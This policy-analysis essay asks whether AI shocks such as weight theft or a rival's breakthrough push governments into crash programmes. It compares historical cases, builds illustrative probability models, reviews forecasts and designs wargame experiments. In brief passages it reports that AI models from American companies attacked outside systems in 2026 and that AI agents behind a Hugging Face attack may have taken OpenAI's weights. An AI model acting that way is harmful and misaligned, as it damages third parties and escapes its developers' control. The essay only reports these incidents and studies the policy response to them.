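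No sudden shock prompted the most prominent call for an AI crash programme. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The commission wanted the government to have the money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies. Congress did not act on the proposal.

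The rival breakthrough came two months later, on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

As in the autumn of 1949, a rival had made a surprising advance and a plan for a crash programme was already written, but the government did not launch one. Some federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from their devices. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then reversed the decision in July. The $500 billion Stargate datacentre project, announced the day after R1's release, was a private venture that its backers had been planning for some time.

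One likely reason for the difference is that the government didn't need to start the work itself. No company was going to build a hydrogen bomb on its own, but American technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. A government in that position can respond to a rival by clearing obstacles for its companies, which costs much less than a crash programme and attracts less attention.

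In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort the order compared with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The order bound federal agencies but provided no new money, and its purpose was to speed up science with AI rather than to reach AGI first. It came ten months after DeepSeek released R1, too late and with too different a goal to count as a direct response.

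### The American response in 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. After Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in April, the administration drafted an order for government reviews of powerful models before release. Trump postponed it on 21 May, saying the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to voluntarily submit models 30 days before release.

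Trump had a lead and gave it as his reason for not slowing down. This counts somewhat against the causal view, in which a comfortable lead leaves room for caution.

The next shocks came from American companies' own models, whose attacks on outside systems became public from 21 July. Three government responses followed in late September and early October:

- On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported the plan. The next exchange was due by November.
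- On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as a form of self-policing.
- On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

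The dialogue came less than three weeks after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The accusation did not stop the two governments from agreeing to talk, though that is a modest achievement.

The Super Intelligence Force's job is coordination, although its name suggests a crash programme. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* says the force will not operate as an AI research laboratory and has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult consumers and religious organisations, which a secret weapons project would be unlikely to do.

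The task force's purpose is partly competitive. Trump wants it to ensure that America continues to lead, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". It is unclear which event prompted the task force. Trump presented it as the next step after the accord, but Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that he had promised an AI task force a month earlier. Counting from the announcement, its report is due at the start of February 2027, so in December 2026 the group could still have recommended a crash programme, tighter rules or very little.

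### The cases compared

Each delay below starts on the day the public learned of the shock, except in Fuchs's case, where it starts on the day Truman probably heard.

| Shock | Response | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Order to develop the hydrogen bomb | 4 months | First stage of a crash programme |
| Fuchs's confession, 1950 | Secret order to prepare for production | 5 weeks | Faster crash programme |
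| Sputnik, 1957 | ARPA, then NASA | 4 months; 10 months | New agencies, partly reorganisation |
| Theft of personnel records, 2015 | US-China promise on commercial hacking | Under 4 months | Agreement, with no legal force |
| Leak of LLaMA's weights, 2023 | Letter from two senators | 3 months | Almost nothing |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | App bans and chip restrictions | Days to 3 months | Regulation, partly reversed |
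| Mythos, 2026 | Order on reviews before release | About 2 months | Voluntary regulation |
| AI companies' security incidents, 2026 | US-China dialogue | 9 weeks | Agreement to talk |
| The same incidents | White House accord | 10 weeks | Voluntary promises by companies |
| The same incidents | Super Intelligence Force | 11 weeks | Coordination and a report |

The only crash programme among these responses began after a rival breakthrough, and the discovery of a theft then sped it up. However, the table includes no theft of a leading AI model, which a government might treat as both a theft and a breakthrough.

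These rows can't reliably show how often shocks lead to crash programmes. People remember Sputnik because so much followed it, and tend to forget the surprises that governments ignored. To illustrate with invented numbers, if four of 40 comparable shocks since 1945 had led to crash programmes, the true rate would be 10%. If historians remembered all four but only six of the other 36, their list would show 40%. Britain, France and China tested atomic bombs in 1952, 1960 and 1964, but those tests rarely appear on lists of great technological shocks, and none led the United States to start anything like the hydrogen bomb programme.

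Some shocks get no official response because the government isn't told about them. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. The *New York Times* revealed the breach a year later and reported that the company had told its staff but not the public or the FBI.

Counting only the crash programmes that followed a shock is the opposite error, because fear of a rival can also start one. Bundy notes that Franklin Roosevelt ordered the atomic bomb out of fear of a German effort that turned out not to be the threat he imagined. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. Belief was also enough in 1950, when Truman's advisers nodded without knowing what the Soviet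 Union was doing.

Individual cases are still useful, because one well-documented example can refute a universal claim. A rival breakthrough can cause a crash programme, as it did with the hydrogen bomb, but DeepSeek R1 didn't cause one even though one had been proposed. Dated documents can also help separate the causes of a decision, as they do for Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb.

The most recent rows are the least reliable, because governments can keep a crash programme secret. Newspaper readers in early 1950 would have known that Truman was continuing research on the hydrogen bomb, but not that he had secretly ordered the commission on 10 March to prepare to produce it.

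## Estimating the chance that all three shocks occur together

The chance of a theft, a rival breakthrough and a crash programme in the same year depends heavily on how the three are related. In the example below, it is 1.8% if they are independent, about 7% if they share a common cause and 9% if one leads to the next. The probability of each shock on its own is the same in all three cases.

The example assumes a 30% chance of a theft in a given year, a 30% chance of a rival breakthrough and a 20% chance of a crash programme. These figures are illustrative because the historical cases are too few and too selective to base real estimates on.

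### The same year calculated three ways

If the shocks are independent, the chance of all three is the product of their separate chances:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018, or 1.8%

The chance of a year with no shocks is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392, so the chance of at least one is about 61%.

In the causal version, a theft raises the chance of a breakthrough to 60%, because the thief has the leader's model. A theft and a breakthrough then happen together in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of years. Breakthroughs must still occur in 30% of years overall, so 12% of years must have a breakthrough without a theft. Since 70% of years have no theft, the chance of a breakthrough in those years is 0.12 / 0.7, or about 17%.

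Suppose also that a government that has seen both a theft and a breakthrough starts a crash programme half the time. All three shocks then occur in 0.18 × 0.5 = 9% of years. Crash programmes start in 20% of years overall, so the remaining 11 percentage points come from the 82% of years without both a theft and a breakthrough. The chance of a crash programme in each of those years is therefore 0.11 / 0.82, or 13.4%. The chance of a year with no shocks is 0.7 × 0.829 × 0.866 = 0.502, so the chance of at least one is about 50%.

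In the common-cause version, AI capability leaps in 30% of years. In a year with a leap, the chances of a theft, a breakthrough and a crash programme are 70%, 70% and 50%. To keep the same totals, they must be about 12.9%, 12.9% and 7.1% in other years. The three shocks are independent of one another within each kind of year, so the chance of all three is:

0.3 × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.129 × 0.129 × 0.071) = 0.0735 + 0.0008 = 0.074, or 7.4%

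Nearly all of the chance that the three shocks occur together comes from years with a leap. The chance of no shocks is 0.3 × (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5) + 0.7 × (0.871 × 0.871 × 0.929) = 0.507, so the chance of at least one is about 49%.

| Shocks in the year | Independent | Causal | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 years in 100 | 50 | 51 |
| One | 43 | 29 | 26 |
| Two | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Three | 2 | 9 | 7 |

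As with two shocks, clustering changes only how the shocks are spread across the years. Every version has 80 shocks per hundred years, but each time three fall in the same year instead of separate years, two more years have none.

When the shocks cluster, fewer years have any shock, but years with all three are four or five times as common. A developer can usually recover from a single shock, so counting only the years with any shock would make the clustered versions look misleadingly safe compared with the independent one. If each year had the same chances, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the probability of at least one three-shock year over five years would be about 9% in the independent version, 38% in the causal version and 32% in the common-cause version.

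If the chances in a given year are 30% for a weight theft, 30% for a rival breakthrough and 20% for a government crash programme, the chance of all three could be anywhere from zero to 20%. It would be zero if each shock ruled out the others for the rest of the year, and 20% if crash programmes happened only in years with both a theft and a breakthrough.

### What preventing the theft would change

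Suppose developers' security becomes good enough to stop every theft, and nothing else changes. In the causal version, the chance of a breakthrough falls from 30% to about 17%, and the chance of a crash programme falls from 20% to about 13%. In the common-cause version, neither chance changes, because the leaps still happen.

| Chance in a year | Causal, before | Causal, thefts prevented | Common cause, before | Common cause, thefts prevented |
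|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 30% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| Crash programme | 20% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Breakthrough and crash programme together | 11% | 2% | 11% | 11% |

The last row matters most to a government deciding what to prepare for. In the causal version, spending on weight security also protects against the other two shocks. In the common-cause version, it protects only against theft. That may well be worth the money, but the government still faces a rival breakthrough and a crash programme together in one year out of nine. It would need separate plans for those, such as an agreement with the rival or rules on what an emergency programme may skip.

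The chance that all three shocks occur together is a poor measure of success here. It drops to zero in both versions because one of the shocks can no longer happen.

### Why counting can't tell the two apart

Even a long record of how often the shocks occur could not separate the causal and common-cause versions above. Their frequencies differ slightly with the inputs used there, but other inputs for the common-cause version make them identical. In one such case, leaps come in 15.5% of years, and in those years a theft and a breakthrough are certain and a crash programme has a 56% chance. In all other years, a theft and a breakthrough each have a 17% chance and a crash programme has a 13% chance.

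Thefts then occur in 0.155 + 0.845 × 0.171 = 30% of years, as before. A theft and a breakthrough coincide in 0.155 + 0.845 × 0.171 × 0.171 = 18% of years, and all three shocks in 9%. Before rounding, every combination of the three shocks is exactly as common as in the causal version, so nobody could tell the two versions apart, even from a million years of records. Yet preventing every theft would cut breakthroughs to 17% of years in the causal version and leave them at 30% in this one.

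Researchers need more than the frequencies of the three shocks. They need further information, such as when the rival breakthroughs happened, or a way to add or remove a theft while keeping everything else the same. Forecasters can do the latter in a thought experiment and game designers in an exercise.

### Asking forecasters in pairs

In a paired conditional forecast, the same person estimates the chance of a crash programme next year if there is a theft and the chance if there isn't. The gap between the two estimates shows how strongly the forecaster links the events. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting site, uses this format to link four possible events to the risk of human extinction from AI.

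However, asking for the probability with and without a theft doesn't reveal the cause. A perfectly informed forecaster would answer 35% with a theft and 13% without in the causal version, and 37% and 13% in the first common-cause version. In that second case, the theft has no effect on the government, but it is a sign that there has been a leap.

The remedy is to state in each question whether a leap has occurred. The table gives the correct chance of a crash programme under each condition, assuming that in the causal version leaps have no effect of their own.

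| Condition | Causal | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leap and theft | 35% | 50% |
| Leap, no theft | 13% | 50% |
| Theft, no leap | 35% | 7% |
| Neither | 13% | 7% |

A forecaster who thinks the theft matters will give different answers in the first and second rows. One who thinks only the leap matters will give the same answer in both and a lower one in the third. Most forecasters would probably give some weight to both, and comparing their answers across the rows would show how much.

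Forecasting questions should set a minimum size for a crash programme and define a rival's breakthrough by a test that someone will run. They should also require the theft to come first. Otherwise, a government project that attracts spies would count as evidence that thefts lead to projects. The hardest problem is that nobody can settle a question about a theft that stays secret, so forecasters usually have to predict a theft that becomes public, which is also the kind most likely to provoke a government.

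Another approach is to ask forecasters for the probability of each of the eight combinations of the three shocks, and require the probabilities to add up to 100%. This prevents the conjunction fallacy, since the chance of a theft is then the sum of the four combinations that include one. It also discourages the multiple-stage fallacy, because forecasters don't multiply a string of separate guesses.

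### The forecasts that exist

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried something similar in *Conditional Trees* (2024), for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records), and used the interviews to write 75 questions about events that might change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

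Eight superforecasters gave an average chance of 39% to an AI arms race by 2030 with no clear winner, and four experts gave it 38%. Either of two outcomes would count as such a race. In one, the American and Chinese governments each spend at least 0.5% of GDP on AI research over two years, joint research between the countries falls by half, and their economies remain similar in size. In the other, private investment in AI reaches 0.5% of world output and no single technology company dominates.

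The arms race barely changed their estimates of extinction risk. On average, the superforecasters left theirs unchanged and the experts multiplied theirs by 1.1. This counts against the view that a race is dangerous in itself, though there were only four experts. The second route to a yes involves no government programme, so neither 38% nor 39% is a forecast of a crash programme.

A closer match among the 75 questions is whether a single American AI programme will receive at least 0.5% of federal spending within a four-year period before 2040, in what historians later regard as a race with another country. McCaslin and colleagues used only some of the questions in their main survey and left this one out. None of the 75 is about stolen weights.

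McCaslin and colleagues also asked superforecasters for the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of four events, and seven forecasters answered. Two of the events were a panel of experts judging that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible and cheap, and AI systems killing more than a million people without an effective response. The forecasters gave a 2.8% chance of both happening. In earlier surveys they had given the events 39% and 6% respectively, which would imply a 2.3% chance of both if they were independent. That suggests a weak link at most, but the forecasters may have changed their minds in the months between surveys.

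Two of the seven respondents roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between the main survey and the one on combinations. The researchers say the cause could be events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. If it was the exercise, imagining a cascade in detail may itself raise people's estimates of the danger.

The forecasts for events up to 2030 were also unstable. The same superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question and later about twenty. The correlation between their quick and slow conditional forecasts was only 0.2 for these events, compared with 0.92 for later ones. The links in the trees may not be causal, because the interviewers didn't ask which event caused which.

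The most careful forecast for crash programmes comes from a three-hour workshop run by the think tank IAPS and reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered the first AI system that makes AI research ten times as fast. Assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that it comes from a government-led project, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

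The 34% breaks down into five types of project:

- a consortium of several laboratories, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- a company nationalised partway through the work, 4%
- a company legally compelled to build the system, 3%

The seizures and emergency powers in the written scenarios account for only about a fifth of the total. Halfway through, the organisers showed the participants data on 35 past American innovations. Government-led projects had produced 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the AI developments. A model that weighted all five categories equally gave a 59% chance for the new system. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the data, but their final answers stayed close to their first ones.

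The 34% is the chance that a government made the leap in capability, given that the leap happened. It isn't the chance that a leap would lead to a crash programme, because an emergency programme launched in response to a private company's leap would not count. Several participants thought the government more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it than to build one itself. They also thought that a Chinese advance close to or beyond American AI would make a government project more likely, and that a national security shock could greatly increase what the government was willing to spend. Those last two links matter for estimating the chance of all three shocks together, but the organisers didn't ask participants to quantify either.

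Public forecasts provide even less evidence. In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance of a takeover of an American AI company or project before 2029. Spread evenly over the remaining three years or so, that is 6% or 7% a year. The illustrative 20% for crash programmes is about three times that annual rate, though a government could start a crash programme without taking over anything. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 71 forecasters gave a median date of May 2028 for an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects. The middle half of their distribution ran from October 2025 to December 2038. They made these forecasts in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

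Lower figures like these can rule out some scenarios. If the chance of a crash programme were only 7% a year, the causal version above could not be right, because it assigns 9% to programmes that follow a theft and a breakthrough alone. Anyone who believed the 7% would have to lower their estimate of the chance of a theft, its effect on the rival, or the government's response.

Forecasts of theft are the weakest. A Metaculus question on whether any leading laboratory's weights will be stolen or leaked before 2030 had only six forecasters. In September 2026, 14 Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm by the end of the year that the AI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had taken OpenAI's weights. An older Metaculus question, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), drew 57 forecasters, who gave a 1% chance of a leak or hack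 by the start of 2023, and neither happened. About two months later, the weights of a different model, LLaMA, leaked, so a good forecast about one model can miss a risk that many models share.

The strength of a developer's defences provides another check on the 30%. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* counts a developer as robustly protected against a given class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights in under two months. At that level of protection, a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, and six independent attempts in a year have a 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% chance of at least one success. The illustrative 30% is therefore plausible for a well-defended developer under constant attack, but much too high for one whose only serious attacker expects to get one attempt. Repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, however, since they may meet the same defences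 each time.

### Testing the link with matched exercises

Forecasts of this kind can show that forecasters expect a theft to change what a government does, but not that it would. An exercise can at least show what people do when they face the decision. The designers would write one scenario and decide at random, before each session, whether the players will learn of a theft, keeping everything else the same, including how capable the AI is. The players would choose whether to start a crash programme, so the designers could not script one.

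The sessions without a theft would need other bad news of similar length and urgency, such as a fire at a large datacentre. Otherwise the theft might seem to cause crash programmes that any alarming message would have provoked.

Judges who don't know which version of the game a group played should decide whether its decisions amount to a crash programme. The facilitator is a poor choice because they know the version and may have a theory about it. The designers write the definition of a crash programme before the first game, an assistant removes all mention of the theft or the fire from the record of the players' decisions, and the judges apply the definition to that record. The IAPS workshop proposed a similar test for its own threshold, in which a blinded panel would compare the quality of work by research teams given ten weeks without recent AI and teams given one week with the new system.

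The number of games depends on the size of the difference that the researchers hope to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of games with a crash programme in the two groups, a standard formula for the number of games in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the theft made no difference, the test would wrongly report one in about 5% of experiments. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For crash programmes in 60% of games with a theft and 30% of games without:

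n = 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.3² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09 = 39.2

That makes 40 games in each group, or 80 altogether. Smaller effects require more games. Detecting the difference in the causal version, 35% with a theft and 13% without, would take 57 games in each group, and detecting a difference between 40% and 30% would take about 350 in each.

Existing series are too short for this. RAND ran *Two Moonshots* and *Cyber Surprise* six times each. With six games in each group and true rates of 60% and 30%, the group with the theft would fail to produce more crash programmes than the other about one time in five. The 43 recorded games of *Intelligence Rising* took nearly four years, so 80 at that pace would take about seven. But RAND has run hundreds of its two-hour sessions, and with about 13 players in each, 80 more would need roughly a thousand people. (They would still provide only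 80 results, because players in the same room influence one another.)

The same 80 games could also test for a common cause. The designers would run four versions of the scenario 20 times each: one with only a theft, one with only a recent leap in capability, one with both and one with neither. They could then compare the 40 games that include a theft with the 40 that don't, and do the same for the leap. This works well if a theft has roughly the same effect with or without a leap. If a theft alarms players only when there has also been a leap, the designers would need more games to detect that pattern.

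An exercise can't test every link in this way. Whether a stolen model lets a rival catch up depends on chips, engineers and how well the model does research, and in a game the facilitator decides all of these. Forty games in which thefts led to breakthroughs would mostly measure the facilitator's opinion. Random assignment doesn't make the players resemble a real cabinet either, though recruiting former officials would help. Asking forecasters to predict the result beforehand would also improve the experiment, because it would test the forecasters too. Metaculus has already combined scenario planning and forecasting in a two-day workshop, where its professional forecasters and outside experts assessed AI policies.

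A statistically insignificant result would not show that thefts have no effect on the chance of a crash programme. Suppose 18 of the 40 games with a theft ended in a crash programme, compared with 14 of the 40 without. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +31. This range is consistent with theft making crash programmes somewhat less likely, and also with theft having the full effect the experiment was designed to detect.
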